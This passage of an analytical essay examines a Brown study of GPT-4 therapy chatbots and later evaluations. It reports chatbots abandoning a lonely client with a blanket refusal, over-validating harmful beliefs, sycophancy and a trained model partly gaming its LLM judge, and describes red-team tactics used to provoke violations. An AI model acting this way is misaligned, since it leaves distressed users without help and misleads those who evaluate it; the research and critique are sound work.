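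In a third case, a client wrote "I'm worthless" and "I have nothing other than drugs". Neither the human counselor nor the LLM picked up these signs of depression and drug use. P1 thought the client needed weekly sessions, with homework, from a professional trained in CBT. P1 also thought a better counselor would have asked about the depression, suggested some temporary strategies and then made a referral.

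This case makes the LLM's refusals look less like caution. It stopped when a client used the word "depressing", but carried on with a client who had nothing left but drugs. In the 2024 version, Iftikhar and colleagues list substance use among the subjects that made the LLM refuse, so it reacted to some mentions of drugs but not to others. They describe the refusals as responses to sensitive keywords. Adding a helpline number to the refusal message would be an easy improvement, but this client wouldn't have seen it, because the LLM never refused.

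### How many of the violations did humans commit?

The researchers didn't apply their list of 15 violations to the human sessions. If they had, they would certainly have found some. One violation, "Boundaries of competence", is failing to recognize one's limits and refer the client. That applies at least as well to the human who kept going with a client who self-harmed as to the LLM, which identified a limit but handled it badly.

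The human counselors also sometimes over-validated harmful beliefs. Iftikhar and colleagues write that this was "significantly more prevalent" in the LLM's sessions, but they give no counts, so "significantly" can't mean statistically significant here. The psychologists also found a fault that isn't on the ethics paper's list. Some of the counselors risked using techniques without good evidence behind them, such as inner child work (exploring childhood hurts as if caring for one's younger self) and unstructured venting.

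The human counselors and the LLM differed more clearly on other violations. The humans listened more, lectured less, and paid more attention to a client's culture and religion. Abandonment appears only in the LLM's sessions. Deceptive empathy does too, but the researchers defined it as coming from a speaker with no self, so the human counselors could not have committed it.

### The choice of comparison group

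The humans in this comparison were volunteers with at most 40 hours of training, working by text in single sessions on one platform. They are a sensible group to choose because peer support is one of the main ways to reach people who can't see a psychologist. Iftikhar and colleagues report that the United States has about thirty psychologists for every 100,000 people.

But the result applies only to replacing volunteers like these. To compare an LLM with licensed therapists, the researchers would have needed therapists to hold the same kind of text sessions. The psychologists could mention their own practice in their feedback, but a therapist's memory of their own sessions is a poor control group. An LLM that fell short of volunteers probably wouldn't match good therapists, though the study didn't test this.

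The comparison also can't show whether the LLM is better or worse than no help at all. That would require a group of people who got no help and a measure of how everyone felt afterwards. The reconstructed sessions had no outcome measures, and couldn't have had any, because no client took part in them.

It also matters whether a study compares single messages or whole sessions. Iftikhar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared single answers to 195 medical questions from Reddit, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's 78.6% of the time. The Brown researchers think that a human counselor's empathy is spread over a whole session, in small reactions and follow-up questions that wouldn't impress anyone by themselves. The reply "Oh wow... 3 years??" got the client to say more, but it would lose to a well-written paragraph if each were judged as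 a single message.

Iftikhar replied that human therapists also make mistakes but answer to boards and courts, a point IFLScience also reported. That distinction doesn't apply well to this comparison group, because the counselor who treated self-harm as normal was a volunteer without a license that a board could revoke.

The researchers propose combining the two, with the LLM keeping the session on track and a human peer providing the relationship. The skills in the table do complement each other, and a prompt to return to the agenda might have helped the counselor with the neighbor's dog. But the researchers didn't test such a pair, so their claim that collaboration can make the process safer goes beyond their evidence. A peer with an LLM assistant could still have missed the client who had nothing other than drugs, because the peer and the LLM each missed that client when working alone.

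## Which conclusions does the design support, and which does it not?

The design supports the claim that a chatbot can commit most of these faults while following a therapy prompt. It can't show how often the faults occur, whether they occur in every model, whether prompting makes them rarer, or whether they leave anyone worse off. Much of the coverage also presented claims on these points as findings.

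### Do these faults occur?

One good example is enough to show that a fault occurs, and the public transcripts contain several, including the refusal sent to the lonely client. The researchers fixed the client's messages in advance, which affects how well the transcripts support complaints about pacing but matters much less for a refusal written in reply to a single message.

The only evidence for gaslighting and the three kinds of bias is the peer counselors' accounts, which are a reason to run a test but can't replace one.

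A small, unrepresentative sample does not greatly limit a study's ability to find faults. A software tester who finds a way to crash a program has found a real bug, whether it affects half the users or one in a million. Qualitative research similarly identifies faults, and this has to happen before anyone can count them, because a test with no item for over-validation cannot detect it.

A random sample would have been a poor way to look for crisis failures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress. If the same share of sessions involved such a person, 27 random sessions would have only a 4% chance of including one. Researchers studying how a chatbot handles crises have to look for them deliberately, as the peer counselors did when they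 asked about suicidal thoughts.

Ellie Pavlick, a Brown computer scientist who was not on the team, defended this slow kind of work in Brown University's release. She said that the paper took a team of clinical experts and more than a year, while most AI evaluation relies on automatic metrics that are "static and lack a human in the loop."

In *Ethical decision-making for large language model use*, Fulmer, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wrote a guide for professionals whose clients talk to chatbots. They turned the study's five themes into things to ask about, such as whether the chatbot's advice seemed disconnected from the client's cultural background. They also point out that the data came from a single platform specializing in CBT, and that the themes should be "prompts for inquiry rather than evidence" that a violation has occurred. That seems right, because the list can remind a counselor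 to ask about over-validation, but the counselor has to check the client's own chats to find out whether it happened.

### How often do they occur?

Estimating how often a fault occurs requires a representative sample of sessions, a rule for deciding whether a session contains the fault, and a count of the sessions that do. The ethics paper has no counts. We can still work out what 27 sessions could show if each were drawn independently and at random from all the sessions we want to know about.

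If a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 5% of sessions, the chance that it appears in none of 27 sessions is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 75%.

| Share of sessions with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 27 sessions | Chance of seeing it in 110 sessions |
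|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 24% | 67% |
| 5% | 75% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 94% | More than 99% |

The last column describes the peer counselors' chats, on the assumption that a counselor noticed the fault every time and mentioned it at a meeting. Even so, the longer observation was much more likely to catch rare faults.

By the same formula, a fault that occurs in about 10% of sessions would be absent from all 27 sessions roughly one time in twenty. So if the psychologists had looked for breaches of confidentiality and found none, the true rate could still have been around 10%. If a fault appeared in exactly one of the 27 sessions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 0.1% to 19%.

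The length of the list is also a poor guide to how often the faults occur. If each of the 15 faults occurred in 5% of one chatbot's sessions, about 11 of them would, on average, appear at least once in 27 sessions. If each occurred in half of a second chatbot's sessions, all 15 almost certainly would. The two lists would look similar, even though users of the second chatbot would encounter faults ten times as often.

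In *Smart Software and Mental Health Care*, a blog post about the March coverage, Arnold (2026) objected that seven counselors were too few and suggested recruiting therapists, young people and a control group, with perhaps 450 people in each group. The post overlooks the psychologists' part of the study, and seven counselors are enough to discover that a fault exists. But the objection is fair when applied to claims about how often faults occur. With 450 randomly chosen sessions, researchers could estimate the rate of any fault to within about five percentage points.

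Other studies do report counts, which gives readers figures to dispute. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, raters scored three popular therapy characters, and 71 of 80 ratings (89%) were favorable for avoiding harmful statements and misinformation. The paper also reports a measure of agreement, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues counted violations in seven open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download. In 150 scenarios about confidentiality and records, the models committed a violation in their first reply 12.48% of the time. When they got through the first reply without one, they committed one later 43.85% of the time. Together, that gives:

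0.1248 + (0.8752 × 0.4385) = 0.509

In Wang and colleagues' test, the models failed 51% of the time, and stopping after one reply would have missed three-quarters of the failures. This supports the Brown team's decision to study whole sessions. But Wang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to test ethical boundaries, so 51% is not the failure rate in everyday chats.

### Why the sessions are not a random sample

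The calculations above are generous to the study, because its sessions were neither representative nor independent.

Clients chose whether to make their sessions public, and those who had described abuse or a suicide attempt had more reason to refuse than those who had talked about a difficult boss. Crises may therefore be rarer in the public sessions than on the platform as a whole. Iftikhar and colleagues call the 27 sessions a subset of the public ones, and neither paper describes choosing them at random.

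All the clients had also chosen the same platform, where they expected a long CBT conversation with a trained volunteer. Someone using ChatGPT might type two lines and leave, or return every day for months. Faults that depend on a long relationship would be hard to see in single sessions, and faults that come from applying CBT too rigidly might rarely arise in an ordinary chat.

The sessions weren't independent either, because all 27 used the same model and prompt. As evidence about therapy prompts in general, they are closer to a single observation. If the prompt encouraged lecturing, for example, each new lecture would only add evidence about that prompt.

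The 110 self-counseling sessions have a similar problem, since seven people held them. Each person brought their own life and way of writing to about 16 chats. Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent sessions the clustered ones are worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of sessions, *m* is the number per person, and *r* measures how alike one person's sessions are, from 0 to 1. Nobody has measured *r* for these chats. If *r* were only 0.1, the 110 sessions would give about as much information as 45 independent ones.

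### Do they occur in every model?

The psychologists read output from GPT-4 alone, so the claim that the risks "persist across LLM architectures and prompt strategies" rests on the peer counselors' discussions. To show that the risks persist across models, researchers would have to give each model the same conversations and report the results separately.

The study very probably did not test the strongest reading of that claim, that every model commits every fault. Fifteen faults and seven models make 105 combinations, and the counselors held only 110 sessions. Even if they had divided the sessions equally, each model would have had about 16. A fault that occurs in 5% of every model's sessions would then have a 56% chance of appearing at least once in a given model's sessions, but only about a 2% chance of appearing in all seven models.

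The claim is more believable for common faults. A model that tends to write long replies will probably do so in the first chat, so the counselors could easily have seen that fault in all seven models. They could also have seen a fault return after they changed models or edited the prompt, and "persist" may mean only that.

Iftikhar and colleagues are more cautious in the comparison paper. They write that using one version of GPT-4, along with the counselors' discussions of other models, does not provide "a definitive assessment of all LLM capabilities," and that they don't aim to generalize about LLM counselors. The limitations section of the ethics paper has no such warning, and anyone writing a news story in October 2025 would have been working from that paper.

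The omission affected the coverage. HealthDay's syndicated story *AI Therapist?* (2026) reported that versions of GPT, Claude and Llama were tested and that three licensed psychologists "then reviewed the AI responses." The psychologists never read output from Claude or Llama, but a reader would naturally conclude that they had found fault with both.

### Does prompting fail to prevent them?

A single case of a chatbot abandoning a client despite a therapy prompt is enough to prove that such a prompt doesn't guarantee ethical behavior. HealthDay reports Iftikhar's conclusion in similar terms, saying that prompts alone are not enough to make AI systems safe for therapy.

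The study cannot show whether prompting helps, because it had no unprompted model for comparison. Suppose the LLM counselor over-validated clients in 20% of its sessions. If the rate without the prompt would have been 60%, the prompt prevented most of the harm. If it would have been 20%, the prompt made no difference. If it would have been 5%, the prompt made the problem worse, perhaps because the role of therapist made the model too agreeable. The 27 transcripts the psychologists read would be the same in all three cases, so they cannot show which one is true.

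This is a significant gap, because Iftikhar set out to learn whether prompting could help models follow ethical principles. It would also have been fairly easy to fill. The researchers already had the clients' messages, so they could have given them to GPT-4 with no therapy prompt, with a one-line prompt of the kind people share on TikTok, and with the counselors' finished prompt. The psychologists could then have read all three sets of replies without knowing which was which.

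Twenty-seven sessions with each prompt would be enough to detect a drop from 60% to 20%, but smaller drops require far more sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 independent sessions with each prompt. Using the same clients for every prompt could reduce that number somewhat.

The study also can't rule out that a better prompt would prevent the violations. In the ethics paper, Iftikhar and colleagues argue that psychotherapy can't be reduced to a language task "that can be easily addressed with additional prompting or a new benchmark." They may be right, but their argument is about the nature of therapy, and testing the counselors' prompts can't show that prompts nobody has written would also fail. Petrova went further, reporting that the violations "may be inherent to the current architecture"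 of LLMs. Testing this would require comparing different kinds of model, and the reconstructed sessions included no such comparison.

### Were users harmed?

The Brown study can't show whether therapy chatbots harm clients, because no client took part in it. A study of harm would need people who used the chatbot, a similar group who didn't, and measurements of how both groups were doing before and afterwards.

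The seven peer counselors, who brought real problems to their chats, were the closest thing to users in the study. P9's first-hand reaction was that some replies were "more isolating, confusing." But neither paper reports how the counselors felt before and after a session, and people who test a prompt together every week have more support than most users in distress.

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. They class poor crisis responses and sycophancy as safety failures that may lead to harm, and list them separately from direct harms such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. By that scheme, the Brown team documented safety failures. The reviewers also warn that media reports and lawsuits about individual users are neither representative of the population nor proof that chatbots caused harm.

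The clients in the transcripts weren't reacting to the LLM, though this is easy to forget. *LCAM* (2026), which presents a framework for diagnosing failures in conversations with AI, uses a dialogue from the ethics paper as its worked example. In that analysis, the LLM counselor validates the client's interpretation, "after which the client intensifies the negative self-belief." This wording suggests that the validation caused the intensification, but it can't have, because the client had written their messages to a human counselor before any LLM replied.

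Iftikhar and colleagues had a good reason to avoid live clients. They cite a randomized trial of another therapy chatbot whose users improved, but the researchers in that trial monitored the chatbot's messages and contacted participants with corrections. A trial like that can measure outcomes, but for a supervised chatbot, which is not what most people use at home.

The design can't support the headline of The Debrief's *AI Therapists May Be Doing More Harm Than Good, Study Warns*, because comparing harm with good requires measuring both, which the study didn't do. Sean Ransom, the clinical psychologist among the authors, has made nearly the opposite claim, which isn't a result of the study either. He told The Brown Daily Herald that "the good (of AI therapy chatbots) is so much greater than the bad," and described a patient learning to use one under the direction of a well-trained therapist.

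### "Systematically" and "routinely"

The headline of Brown's release says that AI chatbots "systematically violate" ethics standards, and the summary beneath it uses the word "routinely". Further down, the release says that chatbots "occasionally" reinforce a user's false beliefs, and a caption says that they "occasionally" amplify feelings of rejection.

These words could all be true at once. If each of the 15 faults occurred independently in 5% of sessions, about 54% of sessions would contain at least one. A chatbot could then routinely break some standard while committing each violation only occasionally. Counting every "I understand" as deceptive empathy would push the total higher. The 5% rate is invented, however, and the real rates are unknown.

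"Systematically" can also mean that a fault follows from how a system works rather than from chance. The LLM's identical refusals nearly fit this meaning, although it didn't refuse consistently. But most people who read the word in a headline will take it to mean "nearly always".

The ethics paper is looser about frequency than it should be, using phrases such as "often fail" and "in many cases" without giving figures. It is still milder than the headline. In one of its research questions, "systematically" describes how the researchers identify the risks rather than the chatbots' behavior. In an email to The Brown Daily Herald, Iftikhar also distinguished between faults by frequency, writing that the chatbots "routinely" gave one-size-fits-all advice but "sometimes" gaslighted users. That distinction fits the evidence better than using one adverb for every fault, although nobody counted how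 often each occurred.

The most defensible wording is in NR Times' *Study reveals ethical risks of using AI for mental health* (2026), which reports that chatbots "can fall short" of professional standards.

### Which accounts described the design accurately?

The most common mistake was to merge the two sources of evidence, which made it seem that licensed psychologists had judged live chats with several models. Psychiatric News Alert's *Chatbot Psychotherapists Prone to Serious Ethical Violations* (2025), published two days after Brown's release, avoided this mistake and gave one of the clearest short descriptions of the study.

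| Account | Did it keep the two sources apart? | Slips and overstatements |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University | Yes | "Systematically" in the headline |
| Psychiatric News Alert | Yes, with both numbers | Calls the original peer counselors "human therapists" |
| *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines* | Yes, with both numbers | "Sweeping violations"; credits a peer counselor's remark to a "clinician" |
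| NR Times | Yes | Describes the simulated chats as "selected from" human conversations |
| Fulmer and colleagues | Yes, with both numbers | Describe the collaborators as mainly psychologists, though seven of the ten practitioners were peer counselors |
| Perryman | No | Implies that psychologists read the peer counselors' chats |
| HealthDay | No | Adds prompts for dialectical behavior therapy, which the study didn't test |
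| The Debrief | No | Treats all 137 sessions as analyzed; "more harm than good" |
| The Brown Daily Herald | No | Has psychologists holding the chats, and calls them child psychologists |
| Petrova | No, omits the peer counselors | Puts the list of risks before the sessions |

Some of these errors have an obvious source. Brown's release quotes Iftikhar giving an example of a prompt a user might type to get dialectical behavior therapy, a relative of CBT, and HealthDay seems to have mistaken it for part of the experiment. The Debrief's mistake follows misleading wording in the ethics paper's abstract.

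HealthDay also understated the paper's publication status. It cautioned that research presented at meetings is preliminary until a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. That rule is sensible in medicine, but computer science research is often published in its final form in conference proceedings, where the ethics paper had already appeared. HealthDay also dates Brown's release to 2 March 2026, more than four months after Brown first issued it.

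Petrova told readers that the conversations were simulated and that newer models might behave differently. Both are good cautions, but Petrova attributed them to the researchers, and neither is in the ethics paper's limitations section.

The stronger wording has since appeared in the research literature. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites the study as showing that LLM counselors "systematically violate" guidelines in areas including confidentiality, although confidentiality isn't on the study's list of 15.

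## Do other methods and newer models show the same faults?

Other methods and newer models show several of the same faults. Researchers have found chatbots giving live users advice that doesn't fit them, and over-validating in large simulated tests. Newer models usually do better than older ones from the same company. There has been hardly any follow-up on the peer counselors' reports of discrimination.

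Companies have since replaced every model the Brown team used. By December 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The independent tests described below cover models up to GPT-5.5, and the evidence on later models comes from the companies that make them.

### When the client can answer back

A 2025 randomized trial tested Therabot, the supervised chatbot that Iftikhar and colleagues cite. Unlike the clients in the reconstructed sessions, the trial's users could react to what the chatbot wrote. Huang and colleagues describe the improvements in depression and anxiety as significant. This doesn't contradict the Brown findings, because users can improve on average even if a chatbot sometimes agrees with a harmful belief, particularly when someone is there to correct the chatbot.

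A smaller study came closer to the Brown method. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4 to guide users through the CBT step of questioning and replacing a thought. Five mental health professionals helped write the prompt for this chatbot, CRBot. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 then used it on their own and produced 95 conversations. Four other professionals thought aloud as they read the logs. The researchers asked them to look for ethical and safety concerns, a request that doesn't appear in the printed Brown survey questions.

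The reviewers agreed that CRBot followed the method, and they liked many of its questions. They also found leading questions, misplaced advice and empty praise. When one user barely gave an example, CRBot called it a great one. It took "maybe" as a yes, though a client who says "maybe" is often closer to no. One reviewer saw it challenge anger that seemed a healthy reaction to someone's behavior.

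In the logs, CRBot's messages averaged 29 words and its users' messages averaged 12. The Brown papers give no such count, but their practitioners complained of long lectures from an LLM counselor. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so the prompt probably had a lot to do with the lecturing. CRBot still steered people, even with short replies. A reviewer objected when it supplied evidence against a user's thought, because clients do better if they first come up with the evidence themselves.

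This study provides little evidence about how chatbots handle crises, because the researchers excluded people with severe distress, scanned messages for signs of suicidal thoughts and checked the logs several times a day.

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress a live 30-minute session each with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and guided the chatbot from one phase of the session to the next. PsyPost reports that the chatbot's adjusted average on the CTRS was 38.1 out of 66, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies. When the researchers counted only the six most rigorous of those studies, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

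In Herbener's study, the chatbot did better than the humans at warmth and collaboration, but worse at finding key beliefs, guiding clients to their own discoveries and adapting to the individual. In the Brown comparison, however, the LLM was cold while the humans were warm. The two studies used different chatbots and different humans, and Herbener's raters were graduate students who knew they were rating an AI. Both studies still found the LLM weak at guided discovery and at fitting the therapy to the client, and these two findings are more believable because the studies were designed so differently.

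An older model still scored below a psychiatrist when the raters were better blinded. Psychiatric News (2025) describes an experiment in which 75 professionals rated text sessions by a psychiatrist and by ChatGPT-3.5 without knowing that AI was involved. The Brown psychologists, by contrast, knew that one session in each pair came from an AI. In the experiment, 43% rated the psychiatrist very skillful and 16% said the same of ChatGPT. But there was only one psychiatrist and one role-played patient, so the result may partly depend on that particular psychiatrist.

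*AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports a larger trial with the opposite result. Limbic, a company that makes mental health AI, compared an LLM, the same LLM with Limbic's own software added, and six licensed therapists. The 227 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the clinicians who scored the transcripts didn't know who or what had conducted each session. The trial included the comparison with licensed therapists that the Brown project lacked, but Limbic was testing its own product. The trial also used the CTRS, which has no item for safety, so a chatbot could outscore a therapist and still handle a suicidal client badly.

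### Tests with simulated clients

Researchers have tested most of the newer models with simulated clients instead. One LLM plays the client, the model under test replies, and another LLM scores the replies. Nobody is at risk, and the simulated client can react to what the model writes.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, audited nine chatbots this way. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a harmful belief or help with a risky plan. Each of the resulting 30 users had three conversations with each chatbot, 810 in total. The chatbots had no therapy prompt, so the audit tested general-purpose models, not LLM counselors in the Brown study's sense.

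*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that combines existing datasets with new ones to test 12 models in eight areas, from knowledge of psychiatry to privacy.

| Test | Material | Models | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 810 conversations of up to 10 turns | Nine, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | 13 aspects of psychiatric risk, each scored from 1 to 10 |
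| Xiong and colleagues | Question sets and conversations in eight areas | Six general models, including GPT-5.1, and six built for mental health | Accuracy, quality of support, refusals, fairness and others |
| Huang and colleagues | CBT conversations with five replies each | Mainly two small Qwen models, before and after training | CTRS skills and four safety failures |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,058 scenarios of up to 15 replies | Nine, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | Violations of Chinese professional standards |

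In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behavior, 1.02 out of 10, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

Wang and colleagues, the Harbin group that worked from the Chinese codes, found a similar improvement. Violations occurred in 52% of scenarios with GPT-4.1 and 31% with GPT-5.5. About three-quarters of GPT-5.5's failures came after an acceptable first reply. Two models that other researchers had specialized for mental health did worse than either, at 78% and 94%. The Brown team had left specialized models for others to test. On this evidence, specializing a model doesn't make it more ethical.

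These percentages depend heavily on how strongly the test is designed to provoke violations. Before each new message, the Harbin group's program tried up to 20 continuations, using tactics such as urgency, flattering trust or an appeal to expert authority, and then favored those that led toward a violation. With one model, Qwen3-32B, this search produced violations in 55.7% of scenarios, compared with 31.0% when the tactics were chosen at random. Weilnhammer and colleagues also instructed their simulated users to draw out failures. The rankings and trends in such tests are therefore more useful than the rates, which don't describe ordinary use.

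### How clinicians check an automated judge

An LLM judge scores a conversation using a scoring guide. To check its scores, researchers have clinicians score some of the same conversations and compare the results. They also need to know how closely the clinicians agree with one another, because if two clinicians give very different scores, the judge can't closely match both.

| Test | Clinicians' sample | Clinicians with each other | Judge with clinicians |
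|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 488 ratings of single exchanges, by 27 clinicians | Correlation of 0.41 | Correlation of 0.49 |
| Huang and colleagues | 116 conversations, by two licensed practitioners | Average correlation of 0.58 | Average correlation of 0.56 |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 conversations, by two experts | 92% agreement, kappa 0.83 | 87% accuracy |

(A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

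A correlation of 0.49 is low, but the correlation between clinicians was only 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that their judge is at least as reliable as one more clinician, which is true but not very reassuring. The low agreement between clinicians is also a reason to give less weight to the Brown comments, many of which came from one psychologist. Another psychologist might well not have commented on the same replies. However, the Brown psychologists read whole sessions, which are probably easier to judge than single exchanges.

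The Harbin group got much better agreement, perhaps because its question was narrower. Its experts only had to decide whether a reply had broken a stated principle, not place it on a scale of concern. But the experts rejected about one in ten of the violations the group's judge flagged, and the judge missed about one in ten of those the experts found.

Checking the judge can also change what a test measures. Huang and colleagues dropped two of the 11 CTRS skills from training because their practitioners agreed too little about them. One was guided discovery, which the Brown practitioners found missing when the LLM lectured clients or imposed solutions. Dropping a skill that raters can't score consistently is sensible, but a model could then do very well in TherapyGym while lecturing its clients.

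Judges can be wrong about a particular model too. Huang and colleagues used their judge to train a small model, rewarding it for CBT skill and penalizing safety failures. Before training, the judge and human raters both put the average rate of safety failures at 38%. Afterwards, the judge put it at 13% and the human raters put it at 20%. Some of that gap may be chance, but we would expect such a gap if the model had partly learned to satisfy the judge.

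A judge might also favor models from its own family. Claude models played both the user and the judge in the audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best. When Weilnhammer and colleagues reran Claude's conversations with GPT-5 in both roles, Claude's score for concerning behavior rose from 1.02 to 1.9. They consider the matter settled because this is still lower than GPT-5's 3.02, but GPT-5 got that score in the audit run by Claude, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable. A separate check found that a GPT-5.2 judge and a Claude judge gave closely matching scores (a correlation of 0.91). Any favoritism in the judging is therefore probably small, but it is harder to rule out that the choice of simulated user affected the scores.

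### Advice that doesn't fit the client

Chatbots showed the same fault in later work with live users. Herbener's chatbot did not adapt its techniques well to different students. CRBot restated one user's embarrassment as having a "tough" time, which is a different feeling. It advised another user, who had forgotten a friend's birthday, to explain the lapse to the friend, and the user replied that this would be rude.

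Simulated tests can produce more favorable results. In one experiment in *TherapyGym*, eight prompted models did best at understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, and Gemini scored 0.95 out of 1 for understanding. But each conversation had only five replies from the model, and the patient was another LLM. Restating a client's problem well is also easier than changing the plan because of it, and Herbener's raters found the second skill lacking.

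All eight models did badly at setting an agenda and assigning homework. The Brown LLM counselor had set clear agendas, probably because its prompt laid out the session phase by phase. Prompts can evidently supply some structure, though they are less effective at getting a model to detect that a technique doesn't suit the person.

None of these studies tested the effect of culture separately, although it was a cause of several of the Brown complaints. A test could have clients from different cultural backgrounds bring the same problem to a chatbot, then ask psychologists from those backgrounds whether the advice was usable.

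### Over-validation and lecturing

Over-validation is the fault best supported by later work, though most newer models seem to do it less. In the 810 conversations, scores for reinforcing a user's beliefs tended to rise with scores for sycophancy and for helping with risky plans, so a chatbot that agrees too readily with a sad client may also do so with a dangerous idea. Xiong and colleagues, whose test included GPT-5.1, list sycophancy among the main weaknesses of general-purpose models.

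Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran an experiment that the Brown study's fixed client messages didn't allow. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, then continued the conversation from both the original reply and the replacement. The chatbot's next reply was safer in the edited version, and a difference was still detectable five turns later, so one bad reply makes the following ones worse.

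The client who thought her father wished she had never been born most resembles the audit's depressed or insecurely attached users. Chatbots received middling scores for concerning behavior with those users and behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania. An agreeable chatbot can do much more harm when a client in a manic state wants approval for a reckless plan. The Brown sample of public peer counseling sessions may have included few such people. If so, the study would have understated the danger of over-validation.

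There is less evidence on lecturing. CRBot's short messages show that GPT-4 can be prompted to write briefly. But Anthropic acknowledges that replies from the newer Claude Opus 5 tend to be "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable" in some conversations about reducing harm. None of these tests has an item for what the Brown researchers called gaslighting, although CRBot came close to it when it challenged a user's reasonable anger.

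### Deceptive empathy

None of these studies tested whether a chatbot that says "I understand" deceives anyone. Several professionals liked such phrases, and all four CRBot reviewers commented favorably on how it validated users' emotions. One described it as "really good at giving validation, empathy, and normalization." The reviewers objected when the warmth didn't match what the user had written, while the Brown practitioners objected to humanlike warmth itself. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether chatbots should express such warmth than about how the chatbot behaved.

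Herbener told PsyPost that researchers need to find out how clients interpret warm words once they know a machine produced them. If clients discount the words, the deception does less harm, but the words may also help less.

Dependence on the chatbot, the harm that the Brown practitioners feared, has had more attention. In the audit, chatbots behaved worse with users who wanted closeness or emotional reliance than with users who wanted reassurance, and they began to do so earlier in the conversation. OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that LLM graders check whether a reply contains anything OpenAI's policies disallow, such as encouraging an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, the default version of GPT-5 scored 0.688 in August 2025 and 0.986 after an update that October. The equivalent version of GPT-5.1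 scored 0.945.

Those figures suggest that a company can reduce this fault quickly once it decides to measure it. But the scores depend on what OpenAI considers unhealthy, and a chatbot could score 0.986 and still write "I understand" in every reply.

### Discrimination

Later work has added little to what the peer counselors found about the three kinds of bias on the Brown list. Xiong and colleagues did design a suitable test. They removed every clue to the client's identity from a set of conversations, then presented the same problems as coming from people of different races, genders, ages, religions and incomes, so any difference in the quality of the support must have been caused by the identity. They list robustness, sycophancy and ethics as the general-purpose models' main weaknesses, but not fairness.

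That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't settle P5's report about female perpetrators, because a test of the model alone wouldn't detect a platform's separate filter. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the models outside the companies' consumer products, and they warn that their audit supports no conclusion about users' gender.

### Refusals and crises

The LLM counselor that abandoned a lonely client at night is the Brown example most likely to be out of date. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real conversations. It audited 20,000 conversations with a chatbot built for mental health with several layers of safeguards. Clinicians who reviewed the results found no case of suicide risk in which the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources, but it did not intervene after three mentions of self-harm. On published tests about suicide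 and self-harm, the chatbot produced harmful content 0.4% to 11.3% of the time, compared with 29% to 54% for general-purpose models.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which developed the chatbot. Offering a crisis line is also only part of what P1 wanted. A chatbot could pass this audit by adding the number to a cold refusal, though even that would improve on the refusal in the Brown study.

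OpenAI reports large gains too. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company describes working with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update meant to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support. It reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of what it wanted. Later scores from OpenAI show how uneven the progress was:

| Version | Mental health test | Self-harm intent test |
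|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.893 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.893 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.958 |

The October update greatly improved the default model's score for mental health but didn't change its score for self-harm intent. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, still scored well below the Instant versions on mental health. Whether "ChatGPT" handles distress well could therefore depend on the month and the setting.

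A more basic problem with using these scores to judge refusals is that OpenAI's graders look for disallowed content. The Brown refusal contains none, so it could plausibly pass. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar in their test, where models that gave short, repeated refusals held their boundaries best. They cite another benchmark, PsychEthicsBench, whose developers found that refusing is not enough to make a reply ethical. A test for abandonment has to score what the reply does for the client after declining.

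Anthropic's reports suggest that the typical error has shifted. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refused harmless requests, but that their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 seldom refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, though that claim covers risky requests in general. With a current model, a lonely client is probably less likely to be cut off than in the Brown transcript, and the greater worry may be that the chatbot will continue the conversation and go along with too much.

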